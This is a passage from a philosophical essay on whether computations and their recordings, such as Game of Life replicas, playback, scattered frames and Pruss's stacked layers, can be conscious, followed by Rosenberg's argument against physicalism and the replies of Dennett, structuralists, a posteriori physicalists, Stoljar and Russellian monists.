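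Klein also has a reply to Maudlin, which Standish (2016) summarises in *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited*. Klein argues that Olympia is a kind of *oracle machine*, a Turing machine that gets some of its answers from a source instead of computing them. Olympia's source is the record of Klara's run, and Klein argues that computational theories of consciousness aren't about this sort of computation. His reply works well against Olympia on its own, but less well against Woody, whose cells still compute every step themselves.

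Hardcastle says that Maudlin confuses an algorithm for computing a function, which covers every possible input, with a computation, which is what a machine does on one occasion. A functionalist could use this distinction to say that experience depends only on the steps a machine actually carries out, which would make the idle Klaras and checkers irrelevant. But the functionalist would still have to explain why Woody's steps are real computing and the counter's are not, without mentioning what either would have done in other circumstances.

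Kanai and Ma keep counterfactual sensitivity but don't let idle equipment supply it, because on their account a part that stays idle throughout the run doesn't belong to the system's own causal structure. Adding spare Klaras therefore can't make Olympia experience a toothache. By the same reasoning, an idle clamp shouldn't be able to take an experience away. But this doesn't settle the clamp case, because Kanai and Ma also test a system by interfering with its parts, and a clamp cancels any interference with its neuron. They would have to say whether to leave the clamp out of the test.

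What counts as idle is also unclear. In one of Muhlestein's variations, the researchers power off every cell that never came on during the run. The remaining cells behave as before, since a powered-off cell has the same effect on its neighbours as a working cell that stays off. But a cell that stays off still affects its neighbours, because they might have behaved differently if it had been on.

A different reply draws an analogy with fragility. A wine glass packed in foam is still fragile, even though the foam would stop it from breaking if someone dropped it. In the same way, each of Woody's logic units would still give the right result for all 256 arrangements of neighbours that its detectors might register, whether its own cell was on or off. The projector changes only what reaches the detectors. A functionalist can therefore require each part to have the right abilities of its own, and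 conclude that Woody smells the rose with or without the film. Neither Olympia's arm nor a counter has such abilities. Gidon and colleagues similarly propose that *natural counterfactuals*, which belong to the brain's own structure and dynamics, may matter more than computational ones, but they offer this as an alternative to computation rather than a defence of it.

Intermediate cases may still trouble a functionalist, because the researchers can remove the array's abilities gradually. They can disconnect a single cell's lamp and let the projector replace its light. The cell still calculates its next state, but this no longer affects anything. The researchers can then cut the cell's power. Repeating this for every cell leaves a film shining on unpowered equipment. If Woody smells the rose at the start and not at the end, his experience must fade or vanish along the way while the pattern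 of light stays the same. This resembles Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons, but here it works against people who share his view. Chalmers can answer that replacing a neuron with a working chip preserves the causal organisation, while replacing a cell with a film destroys it.

Standish considers a more radical way to save counterfactual sensitivity. The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics holds that every outcome physics allows occurs in some branch of reality. The alternatives therefore actually happen in other branches, where Woody receives a different question or a spare Klara has to take over. But what happens in another branch has no effect on the machine in this one, so Maudlin would ask how it could make that machine feel a toothache.

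Standish also suggests that only computations with input from a non-computational environment can be conscious. Dreaming meets this requirement, in his view, because a dreaming brain processes its own random noise. The requirement would rule out the replica, because nothing from outside enters her grid. It would also mean that connecting the grid to a source of random noise might make her conscious, which is no easier to believe than the effect of the checker.

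### From playback to scattered frames

The forum post *Some thought experiments on digital consciousness* removes more of the computation in stages. It starts with a three-dimensional cellular automaton that contains a mind and its surroundings and has no inputs or outputs. A computer runs the automaton and saves every frame. Later, the computer loads the frames into memory one by one without applying the rule. Then it stops loading them and leaves them on a disk. Finally, someone puts each frame on a separate disk and moves the disks to different countries or galaxies.

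Each stage removes something the previous stage had. The table also includes the idle clamp, which belongs between the original run and the playback.

| Stage | A changed cell would change later frames | Each frame produces the next | Frames occur in turn | One object holds the frames in order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original run | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Run with an idle clamp | no | yes | yes | yes |
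| Playback | no | no | yes | yes |
| Stored recording | no | no | no | yes |
| Scattered frames | no | no | no | no |

For the original run, the last column means only that one computer goes through all the frames in order.

The forum post tentatively allows that playback might be conscious, since the computer's memory goes through the same states for the same lengths of time. But during playback, frame 100 appears because it is stored on the disk, not because of anything in frame 99. If someone erased the woman's cup from frame 99 after that frame had loaded, she would be holding it again in frame 100. In response, the post suggests recording every transistor while the computer applies the rule, then playing that recording back on a larger computer. This recording would be more detailed, but its frames still wouldn't produce one another.

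Replaying activity in the original tissue is a harder case. *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, an earlier thought experiment by Gidon and colleagues, discusses Searle's remark that simulating digestion doesn't digest pizza. If someone recorded a stomach's muscle contractions and enzyme secretion, then made the same stomach repeat them, it would digest a pizza, so a replay can do things that a simulation can't. This is a reason to expect experience in a replayed brain if experience depends on what neurons physically do, but not if it depends on how they affect one another.

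Whether playback is conscious matters morally. Muhlestein imagines the researchers making all of Woody's pain sensors fire as strongly as possible for a long time. If playback can be conscious, replaying the recording would make him suffer again. Standish thinks the experience belongs only to the original computation, not to the time and place of a replay.

The logician Bruno Marchal had already used a film to get from a working brain to a stationary object, in an argument that he published in French in 1988 and that inspired Woody. He imagines an artificial brain whose parts sit in a glass plate and signal to one another with light. He films the brain, cuts the connections, and projects the film back onto the plate so that each part still lights up at the right moment. The plate now contributes nothing, so he removes it, and then he switches off the light behind the film. Only the moving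 film remains. Motion is relative, so this is equivalent to a still film with an observer moving past it. If the moving film were conscious, a still film would become conscious whenever somebody walked past it, which is absurd.

Marchal takes this as an argument against basing consciousness on physical activity. A functionalist can reject the argument at a much earlier step, when he cuts the connections. The parts then no longer affect one another, so the later steps concern something that has already lost the organisation of a brain.

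In "A Conversation with Einstein's Brain" (1981), Douglas Hofstadter imagines a book that describes every neuron in Einstein's brain at the time of his death and how each responds to the others. A patient reader can convert a question into signals in the auditory neurons, follow the instructions from page to page, updating the numbers, and work out what Einstein would have said. The book is static, like a recording of the woman, but it can be used to answer any question, whereas the recording contains only what she did. Until somebody works through it, the book is like the starting pattern of a grid that nobody has run, and contains no conversation. If the book has a mind, that mind is active only while someone does the calculations, and it isn't the reader's.

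Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), which inspired the forum post, also describes a scattered computation. A software copy of a man counts aloud to ten while his states are computed out of order and on machines far apart. He notices nothing. He concludes that a mind can assemble itself from states scattered anywhere in space and time, like dust, because the pattern connects the states wherever they are. One character starts a universe based on a cellular automaton, runs it briefly and shuts it down, expecting it to continue without a computer.

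Each of the man's states contains the memories it would have contained in the normal order, so he would count to ten in the same way whether or not the scrambling interrupted his experience. His failure to notice anything is therefore not evidence that his experience was uninterrupted.

The steps of a computation can be far apart in space and time and still be connected. Standish describes another of Marchal's ideas, the *universal dovetailer*, a program that eventually runs every possible program. It switches between programs, running one step at a time and adding new programs as it goes. If the replica is one of them, huge amounts of unrelated work separate each of her steps from the next, but the dovetailer still computes each step from the one before it. The problem with the scattered disks is that they have no such connection, and bringing them back together wouldn't restore it.

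Without that connection, very little is needed to make a recording. A recording is only a string of 0s and 1s. If neither the positions of the digits nor the links between them matter, any collection with enough 0s and enough 1s contains the woman's entire life, because one can choose the digits in whatever order her recording requires. It also contains every other life of the same length, including versions in which her coffee turns into a frog. On this view, the answer to the forum post's question about whether one data point could belong to several minds at once is that every data point would belong to an enormous number of them.

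The orderliness of our world counts against the dust theory, as Egan himself has pointed out. If every possible sequence of experiences existed among the dust, we would have no reason to expect such order. Supporters could reply that some sequences count for more than others, but they would need a principle for deciding which, and the dust theory doesn't include one. Functionalists can answer more simply by requiring each state to produce the next. This excludes the dust, the stored recording and ordinary playback, even without the requirement that changing one state would have changed the rest.

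### A life that happens all at once

Pruss (2024), in *Computationalism and subjective time*, describes a case that meets this requirement but still seems to lack something. He imagines a world with three spatial dimensions and laws different from ours. Two special kinds of particle, E for "empty" and F for "full", form horizontal layers, each of which is a Life grid. A version of Conway's rule determines whether an E or an F appears directly above each particle, based on that particle and its eight neighbours in the same layer. A blinker in one layer therefore produces a blinker turned 90 degrees in the layer above, and one in the original orientation in the layer above that.

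In this world, a cause and its effect happen at the same moment. When the bottom layer exists, so do all the layers above it, without limit, and every particle then vanishes. If Life can contain a conscious person and the bottom layer contains her starting pattern, her whole life happens at a single instant, with each stage above the one that causes it. She drinks her coffee, for example, above the place where she pours it.

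The stack differs from a stored recording because each layer produces the next. If one particle in the bottom layer had been different, everything above it could have been different too. Of the conditions in the table, Pruss has removed only the one that frames occur in turn. He thinks it would be ad hoc for a functionalist to insist that a mind's states must follow one another in time. He recommends that believers in the computational theory accept that the order of events in someone's experience need not have anything to do with time outside it.

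A physical version in our world, which would take some time, could be a tall stack of real Life arrays, each reading the lamps of the array below and then keeping its own pattern lit. The woman's life would move up the stack, and faster lamps would shorten the time it took. Her states would occur in the same order at any finite speed. Someone who thinks a grid in a desert could run 10¹⁸ times too slowly without affecting her experience has little reason to object to a faster stack. Pruss's world is the limit of increasing the speed, where one state still depends on another but no longer comes after it. Maudlin could reasonably object to this limiting case, since his supervenience claim assumes that experiences have dates and durations. A toothache that lasts five minutes for the person who has it, but takes no time in the world where it occurs, has a duration only if the order of causes can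 provide one.

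## Whether on/off patterns can add up to felt qualities

Pruss says only that his E and F particles differ and follow a rule. The philosopher Gregg Rosenberg argues that if a world contained nothing more than that, no pattern in it could add up to a felt quality, such as a taste. He uses the Game of Life to make this case in *The Argument against Physicalism*, a chapter of his book *A Place for Consciousness* (2004). The chapter argues against physicalism, the view that physical facts are the only fundamental ones and that all others derive from them.

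### A pure Life world

Rosenberg defines a *pure Life world* as a Life world whose only fundamental facts are those its physics stipulates. This imagined world is a whole universe, not a program on a computer. It has cells, two states and Conway's rule, with no lamps, transistors or stones to implement them.

Such a world can still contain things that its rule doesn't mention. If we know which cells are on at each step and what a glider is, we can tell whether there is a glider. Rosenberg calls this *entailment*, because the facts about cells settle the facts about gliders. It doesn't require defining gliders in terms of Life, which we couldn't do anyway, since other cellular automata have gliders too. Rosenberg (1997), in *A Place for Consciousness*, the dissertation that became the book, compares this to friendship. Suppose two people have known each other for twelve years, like each other,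 share secrets and turn to each other in hard times. They are friends, even if nobody can define friendship, and anyone who knew all this and denied that they were friends wouldn't understand the word.

Rosenberg therefore concedes a great deal to patterns. For all we know, a pure Life world could contain things that reproduce, metabolise and pursue goals, and so count as alive. If it has living things, it could have ecologies, and even economies, since an economy consists of functional relations among its members. A café in the grid could go bankrupt. But he denies that anyone in the café would taste the coffee:

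1. The fundamental properties of a pure Life world are bare differences.
2. Facts about experience include facts about qualities, such as how coffee tastes.
3. Facts about bare differences don't entail facts about qualities.
4. So the facts about a pure Life world don't entail all the facts about experience.

A *bare difference* is one that doesn't rest on what either thing is like in itself. Black and white counters differ because each has its own colour, but in the pure world "on" and "off" differ only in that each is not the other. Conway's rule does treat them differently, since three on neighbours turn a cell on and three off neighbours don't. This gives each state its own role, but a role consists only of what leads to what. Rosenberg admits that bare differences are hard to conceive, and that some readers will insist that "on" must have some nature of its own. He eventually agrees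 with them, but a world with such natures would no longer be pure.

He defends the second premise by saying that we observe qualities. His example is a night when he was thinking about his childhood while scrubbing his bathtub. Nothing in his behaviour showed this, and his own evidence for it was a series of images, sounds and remembered emotions. He argues that if he can observe that he was thinking about his childhood, he can also observe the imagery that is his evidence for it.

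His example for the third premise is a field of tightly packed red and yellow dots, which can look orange. Yellow and green dots whose hues are equally far apart have the same pattern of difference, but they don't look orange. So even with colours, the difference between them doesn't determine what colour we see, and the pure Life world has no colours to start with. He thinks adding facts about what *would* have happened doesn't help, because these only link one pattern of bare differences to another.

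Rosenberg also warns against using facts about our world to attribute experience to patterns in the pure Life world. We have no first-person knowledge of even one conscious state there, and he doesn't let us rely on analogy or on a pattern's own reports. He wouldn't accept that a pattern felt pain just because it avoided damage and complained when it was hurt, even though creatures that do this in our world feel pain. For him, the facts about the grid would have to entail that the pattern had experiences.

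Rosenberg is right that the replica's remark about bitter coffee isn't evidence, since everyone predicts the same remark. Ruling out analogy altogether is harder to justify. If a certain organisation guaranteed pain in our world without any special law, it would guarantee pain in every world. Rosenberg replies that we have found only that organisation and feeling go together, and that even many physicalists admit they can't explain why. His warning against analogy is therefore only as strong as his claim that nothing deeper connects organisation and feeling.

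### From Life to physics

Rosenberg thinks that physics has the same limitation as Conway's grid, so the argument also applies to the woman, who is made of real atoms. Physicists distinguish mass, charge and spin, and they have laws for how things with these properties behave. But they have no account of what charge is apart from what charged things do, just as Conway's rule doesn't specify what "on" is apart from how "on" cells behave. Physics has more properties and more complicated laws than Life, perhaps with more dimensions and influences that don't pass from neighbour to neighbour, but none of these additions supplies what was missing from Life. He concludes that if the facts about a pure Life world don't entail experience, neither do the facts about any purely physical world.

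One of his supporting arguments comes from relativity. Observers can assign different masses to the same object, so he thinks a measurement of mass can't record what the object is in itself. This argument is weak because, as he acknowledges, all observers agree about an object's rest mass. He gives a better argument in the dissertation. Suppose that electrons have one inner nature and positrons (their antimatter counterparts) have another, and that the two natures are swapped while everything goes on behaving as before. No experiment could reveal the change, so if particles have such natures, physics doesn't describe them.

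The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Rosenberg's *A Place for Consciousness* makes the same point about Life that Harnad made about simulated planets. But the objection doesn't apply, because Rosenberg stipulates that the pure Life world *is* a world, not a simulation of one. The reviewer also argues that red is the way a surface reflects light, so when someone sees a rose, the red belongs to the rose and not to anything in her head. Physicists can measure this property, and the reviewer says it isn't a pattern of bare difference. But physicists measure how much light of each wavelength the surface reflects, and their account of light and surfaces again consists of quantities and laws. If there is more to reflectance than that, we don't know it through physics.

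Rosenberg's argument is hard to use against the replica because it also applies to the woman. If a description in terms of bare differences and laws is the whole truth about both her body and the grid, the argument implies that neither has experience. That is wrong about her, since we know that she tastes her coffee. Rosenberg concludes that the description of her is incomplete, but the description of the grid may be incomplete too. The argument distinguishes the two only if she has something beyond the description that the replica lacks, and it doesn't show that she does.

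### Dennett's real patterns

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, also uses the Game of Life, but he thinks that much more of what matters about a mind can be a pattern. He counts a pattern as real, even if no one has found it, when some description of the data is shorter than a bit map, which lists every dot. Sending a picture of 900 random black and white dots takes 900 bits. If the dots form five black squares with a few errors, describing the squares and listing the errors takes fewer bits.

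A glider passes this test easily. A bit map of a 30-by-30 Life grid whose opposite edges are joined also takes 900 bits. But if the grid contains only one glider, a full description need only give the glider's position, out of 900, and its form, out of 16. Specifying one of these 14,400 possibilities takes only 14 bits.

Descriptions like this also make prediction easier. Dennett imagines an enormous Life pattern that plays chess against itself. We could predict its next move by calculating the states of a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. It would be easier to treat streams of gliders as symbols and the whole pattern as a Turing machine, and easier still to treat it as a player who wants to win and look for White's best move. This last prediction is risky, because stray debris might break the machine before it moves, but it takes far less work. We do the same with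 people. If someone throws a brick at the woman, we can easily predict that she will duck, but we could never work it out from the light that reaches her eyes. Dennett thinks beliefs are real in the way such patterns are.

Dennett also accepts that two people could find different patterns in the same data and both get rich by betting on them. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far this commits Dennett to beliefs being real, and proposes testing instead how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having the pattern. In a clear case, a short program should be enough to do the interpreting. This would count against Putnam's rock, because someone has to match its states to the automaton's one period at a time.

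By Dennett's test, the replica's belief that the coffee is bitter is as real as the woman's, because attributing it predicts behavior just as well. Rosenberg can agree, since beliefs in this sense are among the functional facts he concedes. Being real doesn't make a pattern of bare differences anything more than that. To defeat Rosenberg's argument, Dennett has to reject its premise about qualities, which he does.

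In "Quining Qualia" (1988), Dennett describes two coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn, who no longer enjoy their company's coffee. Chase says it tastes the same as ever but he has become harder to please. Sanborn says his standards haven't changed but the coffee tastes different to him now. Dennett argues that either could be wrong, and that neither can tell just by attending to the taste whether it has changed or only his reaction has. He concludes that experience has no private qualities beyond how people discriminate, react and remember. If so, the replica has everything the woman has, because it has all her reactions.

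The tasters show that people are poor judges of whether a taste has changed over the years. They don't show that, while someone is drinking the coffee, it has no taste beyond the drinker's reactions, which is much harder to believe. Rosenberg's bathtub story doesn't settle the matter either, because a person can notice that he is picturing a childhood scene without being able to tell whether the picture has qualities beyond its effects on what he thinks and says. Adams (2013) discusses Derk Pereboom's milder proposal that introspection may represent our experiences as having qualitative natures they lack. The woman would then have experiences but be wrong about their nature. Rosenberg accepts that observations of qualities can be mistaken, but he thinks only very powerful arguments could overturn them.

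### Colours as positions

One can also accept that felt qualities exist and say that they are structural. Red is more like orange than like green, and dark orange looks brown, while dark blue still looks blue. A structuralist thinks that a quality's position in the whole network of such relations is what makes it the red of the woman's cup. Rosenberg's dots preserve only one of these relations, the distance between two hues. Red and yellow are in a different part of the network from yellow and green, so a structuralist would expect the two fields of dots to look different.

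In 1928 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap compared this kind of description to a railway map without station names. If the network is irregular enough, we can work out which station each dot represents from the lines alone. If the network of colours is just as irregular, a pattern in the grid could single out red in the same way.

Rosenberg would answer that a station is more than a dot on the map, and that when we look at something red we are aware of whatever *has* the position. This is how red seems to most people. But once we have described how red resembles other colours, differs from them and affects us, it is hard to say what else we know about it, except that it looks like *this*. If that is further knowledge, the structural account is incomplete, so the structuralist has to argue that it only seems to be.

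### Entailment that nobody can see

A physicalist can accept that qualities aren't structural and still reject the argument. Howell (2015), in *The Physicalist's Tight Squeeze*, says all physicalists agree that the truths of physics entail every other truth. *A priori* physicalists think one could in principle know this by reasoning alone, which *a posteriori* physicalists deny. So the second group can admit that nobody could work out the taste of coffee from facts about atoms or cells, but still hold that those facts guarantee it.

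*A posteriori* physicalists usually use water as their model. Nobody could learn that water is H₂O just by thinking about the word "water", but since it is H₂O, there couldn't be water without H₂O. Frank Jackson imagined a scientist, Mary, who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. Most people agree that she learns something when she first sees red. Rosenberg says that what she learns can't be a fact about patterns of difference, because she already knew those. An *a posteriori* physicalist can say that she has only found a new way of thinking about a fact she knew.

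In the dissertation, Rosenberg argues that the water example doesn't rule out any possibilities. We imagine a place like Twin Earth, then decide that our word "water" doesn't apply to the liquid there. That decision is about language, and the place remains as possible as before. Likewise, if a grid without experience makes sense, a rule for using the word "experience" can't make it impossible. A stronger kind of necessity would need a source. The rules of chess make certain moves impossible, and the laws of physics make certain events impossible, but nobody has said which "laws of metaphysics" would make an unconscious grid impossible.

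Kallestrup (2006), in *Physicalism, conceivability and strong necessities*, defends *strong necessities*, which are necessary truths that don't fit the model of "water is H2O". He is answering Chalmers, who argues that physicalism is false because zombies are conceivable. Kallestrup thinks the assumptions about meaning behind that argument give us reason to accept strong necessities within microphysics, and that any remaining objections apply equally to dualists. If so, it is unfair to make only physicalists explain where such necessities come from.

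Rosenberg denies that he is like the man with the magnet, who couldn't imagine how magnetism could produce light. He says he has worked out what kinds of facts Life can entail, and observed that facts about qualities are of a different kind. But the man also thought he knew what kinds of things forces could produce, and an *a posteriori* physicalist may expect a similar surprise about taste. The comparison with light is limited, though. Once we know how electromagnetic waves behave and what they do to eyes, the only thing left to explain about light is how it looks, and the dispute is about how things look and taste.

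Rosenberg's next chapter also rejects two objections, according to *Chapter 3*, hypnagogue's summary on Physics Forums. The first appeals to holism, the view that truths of meaning can't be separated from the rest of what we believe. Holists therefore distrust arguments about which facts determine which others. In the dissertation, Rosenberg answers such worries about meaning by arguing that every scientific explanation relies on the same ordinary grasp of concepts. The second objection warns that giving up physicalism would lead to something even more absurd, because experience would either do nothing or interfere with matter in some spooky way. Rosenberg's own theory of causation is meant to avoid both outcomes.

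### What physics leaves out

Rosenberg stipulated that nothing lies behind "on" and "off", but nobody has stipulated this about charge. Daniel Stoljar uses this difference to defend physicalism. As Rosenberg reports, Stoljar distinguished two meanings of "physical" in 2001. *T-physical* properties are those that physical theory describes. *O-physical* properties are those needed to fully describe what ordinary physical objects and their parts are in themselves, along with any properties that follow from these. If physics describes only what things do, then the woman's atoms may have o-physical properties that no physicist has described, and these may entail the taste of coffee.

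In *Ignorance and Imagination* (2006), Stoljar imagines slugs that live on a mosaic of triangles and pie-shaped pieces. They can detect triangles, and circles made from the pie-shaped pieces, but they can't detect the pieces themselves. A philosophical slug might notice that no arrangement of triangles adds up to a circle, and conclude that circles are something over and above the tiles. It would be wrong, because the circles are made of tiles it can't detect. We may be in the same position with experience.

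Rosenberg objects that a property *of* physical things needn't be a *physical* property, just as a property of an economic thing needn't be an economic property. He grants that this is partly a dispute about labels. His more serious objection, which he calls the *bootstrapping problem*, is that even if electrons have an inner nature, this doesn't explain why a person made of them should have a unified experience of her own, or why that nature should be felt. Stoljar can reply that we don't know enough to answer. That may be true, but it gives us no way to tell which arrangements of matter have experiences.

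*Physicalism and the Intrinsic Nature of Consciousness* (2014) restates Rosenberg's argument as a dilemma. Either the physical world consists only of dispositions, or its dispositions have grounds that no experiment can reveal. Physicalists can accept such grounds only as empty placeholders, and neither option yields the qualities of experience. The article calls it unfortunate that Rosenberg puts the last step in terms of entailment, and that wording does invite the reply about water.

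In the 1920s Bertrand Russell pointed out that physics describes the structure of matter and not its intrinsic nature. *Russellian monists* fill the placeholders by holding that this nature is experience, or something from which experience arises. Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, calls the view type-F monism. It offers a way to avoid the supposed absurdity because, on this view, the taste of coffee belongs to the nature of the things that push atoms around and doesn't have to push them from outside.

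Rosenberg's own view, *Liberal Naturalism*, is of this general kind. He thinks that nature is built from one fundamental kind of thing, which has some non-physical aspects, and that experience is an aspect of causation. On this view, experience extends far beyond brains. Kind, in *Panexperientialism, Cognition, and the Nature of Experience*, says that Rosenberg can avoid some traditional objections to panpsychism by attributing experience but not mentality to simple things. He still has to solve the bootstrapping problem of how simple experiences add up to more complex ones, since ten people each tasting one ingredient of a soup doesn't mean that anyone has tasted the soup.

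### No built grid is pure

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, physical structures can implement cellular automata, but under Rosenberg's purity condition only the bare states themselves can implement a pure Life world. The thought experiment requires the grid to run, however, so the replica has a physical host, and every host has properties that aren't part of Conway's rule. Lamps give off heat, stones have weight, and pencil marks contain carbon. These things are made of the same kinds of particles as a brain, so if those particles have an inner nature, the stones in the desert have it too.

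The argument about the pure world therefore shows at most that the pattern of on and off wouldn't be enough by itself to produce a taste, much as Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough by itself to produce thought. It can't show that a replica someone really ran would feel nothing.

For Dennett and the structuralist, the host's other properties matter only because they keep the pattern going, so stones that maintained the right pattern would work as well as neurons. An *a posteriori* physicalist first needs to know which physical property the taste of coffee is. Stones could have a functional property, but they wouldn't have a chemical one just by encoding the chemistry. On Stoljar's view, the answer depends on properties that nobody has yet discovered.

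Russellian monists face a particular difficulty with the host. If experience depends on what fills the roles of "on" and "off", changing what fills them should make a difference. Suppose that two arrays run the same replica, but a lit lamp means "on" in one and "off" in the other. The patterns match cell for cell, but whatever nature a lit lamp has plays opposite roles in the two arrays. In the dissertation, Rosenberg suggests that such a swap might invert the experiences of creatures in the grid, so that one saw red where the other saw green. By Chalmers's principle of organisational invariance, the two replicas would see the same colour. A Russellian monist can accept the principle by saying that organisation alone determines *which* experience there is. But then the inner nature of matter explains only why there is any experience at all, not why coffee tastes the way it does.

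On Rosenberg's theory, the answer depends on how the host's parts affect one another. He thinks that experience occurs where causes share a "receptive field", which means roughly that they are open to one another's influence as a single unit. An array of lamps might form one such unit or many small ones, and we can't tell which from its pattern of on and off. The stones in the desert are less likely to form a single unit, since they affect one another only when the man moves them.
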